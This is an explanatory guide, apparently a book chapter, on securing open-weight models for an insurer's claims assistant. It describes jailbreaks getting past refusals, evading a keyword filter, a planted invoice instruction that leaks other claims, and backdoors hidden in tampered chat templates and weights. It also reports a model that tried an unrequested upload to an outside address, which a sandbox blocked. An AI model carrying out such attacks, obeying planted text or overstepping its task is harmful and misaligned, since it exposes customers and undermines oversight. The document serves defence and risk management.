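*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in unusual detail how DeepSeek trained its R1 model to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek collected 106,000 questions with answers, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and trained a separate model to tell them apart. That model scored R1's answers during the last 400 steps of training. Training with these scores made R1 more likely to give answers that scored well. It left the underlying knowledge in place, so a jailbreak, a request worded to get around the refusals, can still bring that knowledge out.

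Filtering the training data works earlier. If it succeeds, the model has little to give away even to someone who gets past its refusals.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers removed text on biology that could bear on biological weapons. They used a language model to compile a list of keywords from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, then flagged any document containing two or more of them. This flagged 8.42 percent of the documents in the main part of training. The strictest version discarded every flagged document. A looser version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last 50 billion tokens and restore the harmless ones, which reduced the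 share of documents removed from that part from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

The team tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the original questions right, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing, so the team dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version of the test, where the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, reading and everyday physics.

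The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this is still not a large amount of training, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect finding good data to be the greater obstacle. The question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the material is fairly harmless.

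The insurer might fine-tune the model on old customer conversations, for a purpose unrelated to pathogens. The researchers also tested harmless fine-tuning, using ordinary encyclopedia text. It did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of pathogens. But it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its internal processing. A deployer can thus destroy some of a checkpoint's protections by accident, which is one reason to retest the checkpoint after every change.

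### How far the result carries

These models were small by current standards and lacked the training that turns a model into a chat assistant, and the experiment covered only one subject. Later work suggests that filtering keeps working as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering weakened the larger ones more on the removed subject. Most models a firm would deploy are still far larger than that. It is also unclear whether the finding extends to models trained on genes and proteins instead of text. Some developers of those models have left out viral data as a precaution.

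Vendors may be able to do more than leave documents out. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training steps with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, again as a stand-in for something dangerous. Compared with filtering alone, an attacker would need over 20 times as much medical text to bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one. If a vendor suppressed a subject too broadly, an honest deployer that needed it, such as a health insurer, would also have to find 20 times as much text to teach it to the model.

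The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regards the choice of training data and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* bases this judgement partly on *Deep Ignorance*, which several AISI staff co-wrote, so AISI's endorsement of data filtering is not independent. The AISI paper also cites similar results from Anthropic.

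Filtering seems to remove knowledge much better than it removes bad behaviour, and this limit matters more to the insurer than the size of the models. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered toxic and harmful text from training data, and whose models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suspects that precise facts come from a small number of documents and can be removed with them, while a tendency to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request needs no precise knowledge. Most of the insurer's worries are about behaviour. No vendor could have stopped the assistant from revealing a claim by deleting documents in advance, because the claim did not exist when the model was trained.

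The other limit is secrecy. Several large developers have said that they filter training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. An insurer comparing two checkpoints may know that both vendors filtered out dangerous biology but have almost no way to tell which did it better. Filtering can also remove things a deployer would want. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, warns that the same techniques can delete historical events or whole viewpoints. If filtering had removed coverage of a region's recent unrest, a travel insurer using the model would have no obvious way to notice the gap.

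### Retrieval can put the knowledge back

Retrieval gives the insurer's assistant information that the model never learned, and O'Brien and colleagues tested whether this undoes the filtering. They had a language model write a question for each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts that would be hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract at hand. When given the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. Models that also had circuit breaking mostly failed to use the passage. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

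O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can search for a dangerous document could read it themselves, so the model may not help them much. For the insurer, this is only partly reassuring. Its files contain nothing about pathogens, but its commercial arm might keep security surveys of the buildings it covers, noting which doors don't lock and where the alarm has no sensor. A policyholder can read those surveys only if the assistant retrieves them. The vendor's filtering doesn't cover the surveys, because they were never in the training data, and refusal training may not recognise that a polite question about a warehouse comes from a burglar.

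At the checkpoint level, the objection is wrong about knowledge that the vendor removed and that does not reappear in the input. That protection holds even when the criminal runs the weights on their own machine. The objection is nearly right about everything the insurer adds itself.

### DeepSeek's filter, step by step

DeepSeek runs a service-level filter around R1 on its own website and app, and the R1 paper describes it in enough detail for another firm to build something similar.

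1. After each exchange, the system compares the user's question with a list of words that often come up in conversations about safety and ethics.
2. If no word matches, the answer stands and nothing checks it further.
3. If a word matches, the system puts the question and the answer into a fixed review prompt and sends them to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from the same company.
4. V3 writes a short analysis and lists which of eleven numbered standards the answer breaks, if any. The system uses this verdict to decide whether to retract the conversation.

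The keyword list is there to save money. V3 is built on the same base model as R1, so using it to review every answer would be expensive, while checking for keywords costs almost nothing. *Deep Ignorance* saves money the same way, by sending only suspect documents to a classifier.

DeepSeek publishes the whole review prompt but describes the keyword list only in general terms, so the insurer would have to write its own list. It should probably rewrite the standards too, as DeepSeek suggests. One standard forbids answers that contain private information such as addresses and bank card numbers, but an assistant that confirms the address on a home policy has to repeat it. Another forbids saying the assistant has done things a chatbot cannot do, such as filing a report for a user. That rule suits a general chatbot but would get in the way of an assistant that can look up insurance claims. The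 standards also require compliance with "local policies", which for DeepSeek presumably means Chinese ones.

A more serious problem is that the reviewing model receives only a question and an answer, not the identity of the logged-in user. If the assistant tells one customer about another's broken hip, the exchange looks the same as one in which a customer asks about her own claim. Even if the insurer copies the design, it still needs a separate check on whose data each answer may contain.

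The check comes after the exchange, so a user may have read the answer before it is retracted. This does little harm if the answer was an insult, but a lot if it contained somebody's medical history.

### What the filter achieved

DeepSeek tested the filter on 1,120 risky questions, half in Chinese and half in English, covering discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. It then randomly combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer as unsafe, safe or a rejection. A safe answer engages with the question and warns the user about the risk, while a rejection is either a simple refusal or a response from the filter. People who checked samples of GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with more than 95 percent of them.

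The table gives the results for R1 and V3. DeepSeek tested V3 both as a standalone chatbot and with the same filter around it. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Model and test | Unsafe (%) | Rejected (%) | Safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone, plain questions | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 |
| R1 with filter, plain questions | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 |
| R1 alone, jailbreaks | 85.9 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
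| R1 with filter, jailbreaks | 4.3 | 87.3 | 8.4 |
| V3 alone, plain questions | 17.6 | 8.1 | 74.3 |
| V3 with filter, plain questions | 5.3 | 25.4 | 69.3 |
| V3 alone, jailbreaks | 36.4 | 8.9 | 54.7 |
| V3 with filter, jailbreaks | 2.3 | 46.5 | 51.2 |

Anyone who downloads R1 and adds nothing gets the results in the rows marked "R1 alone". Refusal training handles most plain questions but does very little against the jailbreaks. The filter removed about two thirds of the unsafe answers to plain questions and 95 percent of those to jailbreaks. A self-hosting firm whose copy of the filter achieved even half that reduction would protect its users from many unsafe answers.

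The filter did better against attacks than against plain questions, which is odd, and DeepSeek doesn't explain it. One likely reason is that jailbreak templates are long and full of suspicious wording, so they trigger the keyword list more often. Under the first of the eleven standards, the reviewing model must also check for role-play and other tricks. If this is right, the 95 percent figure applies to well-known templates and is a much weaker guide to how the filter would do against a patient attacker who learns which words to avoid. DeepSeek used a fixed set of templates, and nobody in the test adapted an attack to the filter.

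The filter also worked better on some subjects than others, removing 77 percent of R1's unsafe answers about crime but only 54 percent of those involving discrimination. Requests about crime tend to contain words such as "gun" or "hack", but a question can invite a prejudiced answer in ordinary language. An insurer worried about unfair treatment of customers with foreign names should therefore expect less from a keyword list than the overall figures suggest.

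V3 and R1 share a base model but differ in their later training, and they behaved very differently under attack. With the filter on, both gave few unsafe answers, but V3 still answered half of the jailbreak questions safely, while R1 rejected nearly nine in ten. A filter can make a weak checkpoint safe mostly by blocking its answers. The insurer would get a more useful assistant by starting from a checkpoint that needs less filtering.

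All these figures come from the vendor, which has an interest in showing that its open release is manageable. DeepSeek wrote the questions, the standards and presumably the keyword list, so the list may contain words that its staff tend to use in test questions. The measurements are from 2025, and both models and attacks have changed since. A drop from 85.9 to 4.3 percent is too large for these problems alone to explain, but an insurer that uses a different checkpoint, a smaller reviewing model and its own keyword list shouldn't expect to reproduce the exact numbers.

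DeepSeek's scoring can also overstate the filter's benefit. In a further test in 50 languages, it gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. R1's score rose from 74.2 to 85.9 percent with the filter on, close to the 88.3 percent of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is good evidence that the filter works in languages other than Chinese and English. However, if rejections had earned no points, the filter would have lowered R1's score on the original 1,120 questions from 69.2 to 64.2 percent. Whether a rejection is worth four fifths of a good answer depends on the user, and it is worth less than that to a customer who needs help with a leaking ceiling.

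### Ordinary customers and false alarms

DeepSeek's questions were all risky, so the results do not give a false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic. On the plain questions, the filter removed about 187 unsafe answers, and the number of safe answers fell by about 56, so the filter appears to have withdrawn about 7 percent of the safe answers. XSTest, one of the public tests DeepSeek reports, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. R1 scored 95.3 percent on it, but DeepSeek gives a single score for the whole test and no comparison with the filter off.

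If the insurer lost 7 percent of its good answers, it would needlessly reject about 7,000 of its 100,000 daily requests. The real figure should be much lower, because most questions about premiums and renewal dates contain none of the listed words. But a list written for a general chatbot would flag many customers' reports of fires, thefts and assaults.

Suppose the list flags 3 percent of harmless requests and the reviewing model wrongly rejects the answers to 10 percent of those. The insurer would pay for about 3,000 unnecessary reviews a day and withdraw 300 good answers. Suppose also that 100 conversations a day would produce a harmful answer, the list flags 90 percent of them, and the reviewing model catches 95 percent of those flagged. The filter would then stop 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent of the harmful answers, or about 86 a day. More than three quarters of all withdrawn answers would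 be harmless, and a disproportionate share of those would have been meant for customers who had just been burgled or bereaved.

These rates are invented, but the insurer can measure its own by running the filter over a few days of past conversations and having someone read a sample of what it would have withdrawn. A loose keyword list causes few false alarms if the reviewing model is good, because the list only decides what gets reviewed. A reviewing model that flags too readily does more harm, because its mistakes reach customers.

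The filter misses 14.5 percent of harmful answers. Most of these, 10 percent of all harmful answers, never reach the reviewing model because their conversations contain no listed word, so even a perfect reviewer would catch only 90 percent. Sending every conversation to the reviewer would raise the catch rate to 95 percent if the reviewer did equally well on conversations without a listed word. The insurer would then pay for 100,000 reviews a day instead of roughly 3,100, and the reviewer would have many more chances to flag something harmless.

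### Documents that the keyword list never reads

DeepSeek checks only the user's question against its list. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose main risk comes from its user, but the insurer's assistant also reads policy booklets, claims guidance and, if the insurer allows it, documents sent in by claimants and repair firms.

A repair firm's invoice could contain a planted instruction telling the model to include details of other claims in its reply. If a customer then asks whether the insurer has approved her repair, her question contains no suspicious word, so the list does not flag it and the reviewing model never sees the answer. The filter's miss rate in such cases is close to 100 percent, so the 90 and 95 percent in the arithmetic above do not apply.

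Reviewing every answer would help somewhat, but the review prompt doesn't include the retrieved invoice. The reviewing model might flag a reply about one repair that also discusses three strangers, or it might pass the extra information as helpful detail. The better defences act on the documents and on what the assistant may look up. The insurer can't copy these from DeepSeek's system because DeepSeek designed it for a different problem.

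Filtering misses the burst pipe case in the same way. "What should I do before the assessor comes?" is an innocent question, and the advice to touch nothing is polite and lawful. A reviewer might object if it were told that the leaflet was out of date, but the question and answer alone give it no reason to.

### Vendors that filter little themselves

Copying a vendor's filtering gives a deployer no more protection than the vendor's own filtering does, and some vendors build little protection into their weights. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is a well-documented recent case. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested it on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays TechCrunch's report. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed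 model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got more mixed results. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, much as the insurer would. The model refused most of 30 questions about hacking that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that required building working attacks on known software flaws.

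The wording of the requests probably explains the difference. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise requests that state bad intentions, but it accepts technical tasks that don't. On sensitive biology, it answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. So "refuses nothing" is too strong as a general description of the model, though it seems fair for the kind of task SaferAI set.

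CAISI tested the American models with their vendors' filters switched on and GLM-5.2 as bare weights. The comparison is uneven between vendors but realistic for a deployer choosing between a filtered service and an unfiltered download. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own hosted service and notes that its results might differ. An insurer that plans to copy Z.ai's filtering should first check whether the hosted service has an effective filter.

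The same model resisted planted instructions rather well. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none took control of it. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system had tailored to it, though not as long as the American closed models. So a checkpoint that is weak at refusing hackers can still be comparatively good at resisting planted instructions, which is what a claims assistant most needs. Refusing hackers matters less to the insurer, because its customers rarely ask for help attacking a web browser and it can restrict the assistant to insurance.

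Z.ai seems to have become more cautious since then. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. A firm that downloads the weights would get only the controls built into them.

### Where the objection holds

The objection is right about a criminal who runs his own copy of the model, because he never runs the insurer's filter. The stakes are also rising as open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier in its tests, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Filtered training data might slow the criminal down if he wanted to make a pathogen,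 but writing a fraudulent letter about a fictitious claim takes no rare knowledge.

The filter can still be useful to everyone else. AISI notes that external safeguards are trivial to disable for anyone who holds the weights, but that they can still protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that developers can build them into products. This fits the insurer's position well, since its customers cannot switch the filter off and few would know how to get around it. The DeepSeek figures disprove the objection for these customers, who are the people the insurer owes a duty to.

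The table applies this to the cases above. Its entries for the copied filter assume that the insurer gets results like DeepSeek's.

| Person at risk | Protection from the weights alone | Protection added by a copied DeepSeek-style filter |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who asks a dangerous question in plain words | Considerable, from refusal training | Removes about two thirds of the remaining unsafe answers |
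| Customer who tries a well-known jailbreak | Very little with R1, more with V3 | Removes about 95 percent, mostly by rejecting the request |
| Customer whose claim a planted instruction exposes | Varies between checkpoints | Almost none |
| Customer who receives outdated advice | None | Almost none |
| Stranger targeted by someone with his own copy | Only where the harm needs knowledge that the vendor removed | None |

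An insurer that only copied DeepSeek's filter would therefore address harmful requests from customers but leave its honest customers exposed to bad documents. Putting harmful requests first might be acceptable for a general chatbot. It is probably the wrong priority for a claims assistant, because policyholders rarely ask how to make a weapon, while nearly every answer draws on a document that someone else wrote.

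## Checking the model file and every change made to it

Refusal training and filtered training data protect the insurer's customers only if the insurer's server runs the weights the vendor trained. Anyone who handles the file between the vendor and the insurer can change it, and the insurer's own engineers will also change it if they fine-tune the model or compress it to fit their hardware.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise firms to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning evidence of where a model file came from and what people have done to it. They argue, as quoted by Help Net Security, that no "volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If the insurer puts 5,000 questions to a checkpoint and likes the answers, it knows how that file responds to those questions but not whether the file is the vendor's. The results also no longer apply if someone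 swaps the file a month later.

### The publisher and the exact version

Anyone with an account can publish a repository of model files on Hugging Face under a plausible name. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text, which an insurer might want to use to clean conversation logs. Within weeks somebody copied its description almost word for word into a repository under another account. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the copy topped the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, although the attackers probably inflated both counts. Its loading script installed a program that stole data from browsers and other software on Windows machines. The security firm HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script,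 several named after Qwen and DeepSeek models.

The insurer should therefore ignore popularity and reach the repository through a link on the vendor's own website. It should also fix the version, which it can do by downloading with the commit identifier, a long code that identifies one state of every file in the repository. A repository's default branch points to the newest files, so the same address can deliver different weights on different days. Machines Against Humanity's *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* warns that a clean scan does not establish that the files under a changeable branch name will stay clean.

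A model's publisher may have built it on another company's weights. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined 46 of NVIDIA's Nemotron models and found from the release documents that 27 build on weights from Alibaba's Qwen and nine on Meta's Llama. The origin of the weights matters if the insurer's board has ruled out Chinese models, or if somebody reports a weakness in Qwen and the insurer has to decide whether its copy of Nemotron shares it.

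If the documents don't show which model another was built from, software can compare models by "fingerprints" taken from their weights or behaviour. In one comparison, Qwen models made up 28.1 percent of the nearest neighbours of the Qwen-based Nemotron models and 3.9 percent of those of the Llama-based ones. Shared training data or a shared design can also make two models look alike, so Chang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of descent, not proof.

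### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash, so a match with the vendor's hash shows that the download is complete and unaltered. But an attacker who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the hash posted beside it. A digital signature is much harder to forge, because making one requires a private key that only the signer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

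A large model consists of many files, and signing each separately would make checking them laborious. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, recommends one signature over the whole collection:

1. The vendor computes a hash for every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It lists the hashes in a document called a manifest and signs the manifest with a key tied to its identity.
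3. The insurer checks whose signature it is and whether its own policy accepts that signer.
4. It recomputes the hashes of the files on its disk and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch fails the model.

The insurer should run this check right after the download and again just before the server loads the model. It should also reject any file missing from the manifest, since an unlisted script has no hash to check it against. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried a check of this kind on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model. The check accepted the original and rejected a copy they had tampered with.

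A valid signature means that whoever held the key vouched for exactly these files. It does not show that the model is accurate, fair or hard to jailbreak. If an insider tampers with the weights before the vendor signs them, the signature will still be valid, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing when training ends as well as at publication. A vendor can also sign statements about the model, such as a test score, so the insurer knows who made them and can stop trusting that vendor if they turn out to be false.

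When a model comes without a signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise firms to record its integrity as an open risk. The insurer can reduce the risk a little by comparing the file's hash with one published on a second channel that the vendor controls, such as its own website.

### Files that can run code

Vendors have often distributed weights in Pickle, a Python format that can run any code its author put in the file as soon as someone loads it. Repositories scan for such code, but Help Net Security reports that F5 Labs, a security research group, told firms not to treat the scans as a guarantee. The safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of their layout, so the simplest policy is to accept safetensors and refuse Pickle. If a model exists only in Pickle, an engineer can convert it on an isolated machine and keep the converted file.

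Some repositories also include Python code for models with unusual designs. The insurer should leave the option to run this code switched off unless the model needs it, and somebody should read the code before running it. Even a file in a safe format can be a risk if the program that opens it has a flaw. In October 2026 the security company Pillar Security reported that a flaw in the model loader of Unsloth, a fine-tuning tool, allowed arbitrary code to run. The insurer therefore also has to keep its loading software up to date.

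### The chat template

A language model receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's question as one continuous text. For every request, a small program called the chat template marks where the instructions end and the question begins. The template comes with the model, and in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and Ollama use, it is stored in the same file as the weights. It usually runs after the insurer's input checks, so a tampered template can add instructions that no check has examined.

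Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe tested tampered templates on 18 open-weight models from seven families. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, reports that the models' factual accuracy fell from 90 to 15 percent on average when a question contained a trigger phrase, and did not measurably change otherwise. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible, and the tampered files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. The full paper, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), also reports that in 3,868 trials of AI agents, tampered templates took control of the agents' tools despite every defence the benchmarks offered. Triggered models gave out an attacker's web address more than 80 percent of the time according to the paper, and more than 90 percent according to Fogel. For the insurer, that could mean sending a customer to a fake payment page.

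Template tampering is the easiest kind of tampering to find in this area, because the template is readable text that an engineer can compare line by line with the vendor's original. Some differences will be harmless, such as a fix that makes tool use work. Fogel counted over 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, many of them from third parties, but did not establish how many have tampered templates. Pillar sells a product that looks for tampered templates, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

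A deployer can also use the template for protection. In the same project, a stricter template combined with safety instructions raised refusal of jailbreaks by an average of 12.5 percent across seven models, without harming ordinary answers. If the insurer makes such an edit, it should record it as a change to the model package.

### The internal copy and its record

Once the files pass, the insurer should copy them to storage it controls, sign its own manifest, and let its servers load models only from that storage. Public repositories change and sometimes disappear. The copy should include the licence and the original weights at full precision, even if the insurer plans to run a smaller version, because it will need the originals for later comparisons.

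The record should also list what nobody could verify. For the claims assistant it might look like this:

| Item | What the insurer found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The vendor's website links to the repository | Verified |
| Version | Full commit identifier on file | Verified |
| Base model | The model card names it | Vendor's claim |
| Hashes | Match the list in the same repository | Weak evidence |
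| Signature | The vendor published none | Open risk |
| Weight format | Safetensors only | Verified |
| Bundled code | One Python file, which an engineer read and disabled | Reviewed |
| Chat template | Same as the vendor's original | Verified |
| Training data | Unpublished | Unknown |
| Hidden triggers | Tests found none | Unknown |

Each unresolved risk needs a named owner who decides whether the insurer can accept it. For example, the insurer might accept an unsigned model for explaining policy wording but not for looking up claims.

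### Tampering that behavioural tests miss

The last row of the table stays "unknown" no matter how much the insurer tests. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance.

The security company ProjectDiscovery built a backdoored version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for under $50 and described it in *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026). The model returned the correct action on all 50 ordinary prompts and the attacker's action on all 50 prompts with the trigger. The model also leaked a project's credentials when the company connected it to a coding assistant. Fifty prompts are too few to measure a failure rate precisely, but they do show that a backdoored model can do well on ordinary tests.

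Fogel and colleagues, who also work at Pillar Security and Fujitsu, altered 0.019 percent of the parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They prepared one altered checkpoint for each of two standard sets of harmful requests:

| Version of the model | 115 requests from HarmBench: harmful answers (%) | 50 requests from AdvBench: harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5 | 0.0 |
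| Altered, no trigger | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8 | 64.0 |

Without the trigger, the altered model gave slightly fewer harmful answers to the HarmBench requests than the original did, so an insurer comparing only refusals might have preferred the altered model. On 100 harmless factual questions, the AdvBench version scored 84 percent and the original 87, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few questions.

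Comparing models' weights works better than comparing their answers. Microsoft demonstrated a backdoor called Lazarus that changes fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units in its network. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual changes when researchers asked them to look, but that reliable detection required the original weights. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the base model it claims to come from, before deployment and after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while the backdoor makes large changes in a few places. An attacker who knew about this check might try to spread the changes out, and Microsoft's researchers say that no scan can prove a model safe. In February 2026, Microsoft published separate research towards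 a scanner that could check many models at once for backdoors.

Retraining a suspicious model on clean data is a poor remedy. In another experiment by Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, a backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). Retraining on the insurer's claims conversations would therefore not reliably clean a model that arrived compromised.

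Researchers planted all of these backdoors in their own copies, so the experiments do not show that Alibaba or any other vendor has released a backdoored model. No public evidence establishes that any named Chinese open-weight model contains a hidden backdoor. Microsoft had not observed attackers using Lazarus.

An incident in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge a suspicious act. The AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a detection rule, and the model instead tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. Cohere's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, blocked the connection, so the upload failed regardless of what caused the attempt. In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point describes replaying the moment 64 times. Wes (2026) notes in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the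 destinations varied. This fits a model that invents plausible addresses somewhat better than one with a fixed secret destination, but it does not settle the matter.

### Why a harmless change can weaken refusals

A well-meaning engineer can damage a model's safety training without noticing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists harmless fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour, even in models that were relatively safe when released. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that merging and compressing models can have the same effect, and that performance on ordinary tasks may stay intact.

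Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the training examples become more likely. Suppose the insurer uses 50 million tokens of old claims conversations, in which staff nearly always help and hardly anyone asks for anything dangerous. If the model gets worse at explaining excesses and exclusions, its training error rises and the next steps correct it, but it can get worse at refusing dangerous requests without being corrected because the data contains hardly any. The engineers will also miss this decline if they test the model only on claims questions.

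Refusals also seem to depend on a fairly narrow part of a model's workings. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing a single direction from the internal activity of several chat models reduced their refusals. People who make abliterated models remove this direction on purpose. Fine-tuning could shift it by accident while barely changing what the model knows about insurance.

In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, harmless fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 share a base model, but differences in their later training left R1 far more open to jailbreaks. R1's later training was much more extensive than anything the insurer would do, so the comparison shows that later training can greatly reduce a model's resistance to jailbreaks, but not how much the insurer's own training would reduce it.

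Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, to try to get the skills of each. If one of them is an abliterated model, the result will probably refuse less. Even if all the models refuse harmful requests, they may have learned to do so in different ways, and averaging their weights may not preserve any of them. The insurer also needs a record of where each merged model came from, since any of them could carry a backdoor.

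Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 15 at 4 bits, which may decide whether it fits on one graphics processor. The rounding slightly changes nearly every weight. Most answers stay right because the correct next word is much more probable than the alternatives. With a borderline harmful request, the opening of a refusal may be only slightly more probable than the opening of a helpful answer, so a small error can turn a refusal into compliance. This explanation is plausible but may not hold in every case, and how many refusals are lost will vary with the model and the quantisation method.

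The insurer should preferably quantise the verified original itself and keep the exact settings so that others can repeat the conversion. If it downloads someone else's quantised copy, nearly every weight will differ from the original, so a few malicious changes will be harder to spot. The insurer also has to test the version customers will use, because researchers have built models that behave well until they are quantised or fine-tuned. Each altered version needs a new signature and a record of the checkpoint it came from.

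### A seven-point drop

The insurer tests the model with 500 harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. The model refuses 475 (95 percent) before and 440 (88 percent) after. Its score on claims questions rises slightly, so a team that looked only at that score would approve the change.

To see whether the 7-point drop could be chance, the insurer can compute its standard error:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 500) ≈ 0.0175, or 1.75 percentage points

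A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the drop, from about 3.6 to 10.4 points, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. With the same percentages but only 100 prompts, the interval would run from about −0.7 to 14.7 points, and the insurer could not rule out that nothing had changed.

This formula assumes the two results came from separate sets of prompts. If the insurer used the same 500 both times, it can count the prompts on which the model changed its response. Suppose the model now answers 45 that it used to refuse and refuses 10 that it used to answer. The drop in refusals is still 35 prompts, but the interval narrows to about 4.2 to 9.8 points. Somebody should read those 55 responses, because the model may still be refusing in friendlier wording that the scoring program doesn't recognise.

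The fall from 95 to 88 percent also understates the change for customers, because the model now answers 60 of the harmful prompts instead of 25, or 2.4 times as many. If 200 of the insurer's 100,000 daily requests resembled the test prompts, the model would answer 24 of them a day instead of 10.

### Rejecting, retraining or adding outside checks

Before it runs the test, while nobody has a finished model to defend, the insurer should decide how large a drop it will accept. If its limit were 2 points, the whole interval would lie above it and the fine-tuned model would fail. If the interval included the limit, testing more prompts would help settle whether the model passes.

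Rejecting the change means keeping the vendor's checkpoint. An insurer running a claims assistant often loses little by this, because it can change the tone through its standing instructions and supply the facts through retrieval. Rejection is also the only sensible response to a failed signature check or an unexplained change in the weights, since a backdoor could survive retraining and a filter might not detect its effects.

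Retraining makes sense if the fine-tuning brought a real benefit. The engineers can start again from the original model, mix examples of proper refusals into the claims conversations, and train for fewer steps. They should then test the model on harmful prompts that were not in the new training data, or they will be measuring memorisation. They should also test harmless questions about fires, thefts and assaults, because a model trained on refusals may refuse to help victims.

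An outside filter can catch some of the harmful answers that the model no longer refuses. The filter in the earlier example, whose rates were invented, stopped 85.5 percent of harmful answers, so between three and four of the 24 would still reach customers each day. That is fewer than the 10 from the original model without a filter. But the original model with the same filter would let through only one or two, so the insurer needs a good reason to accept the modified model. The calculation also assumes that the filter works equally well on answers the original model would have refused, which the insurer would have to test.

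## Controlling who can use the model and what they send it

A genuine, unaltered checkpoint will respond to anyone who can reach it. A vendor that hosts a model requires an API key with every request, but software for running a model yourself often doesn't by default. The insurer has to add that requirement before it deals with what its customers type.

### Servers that anyone can reach

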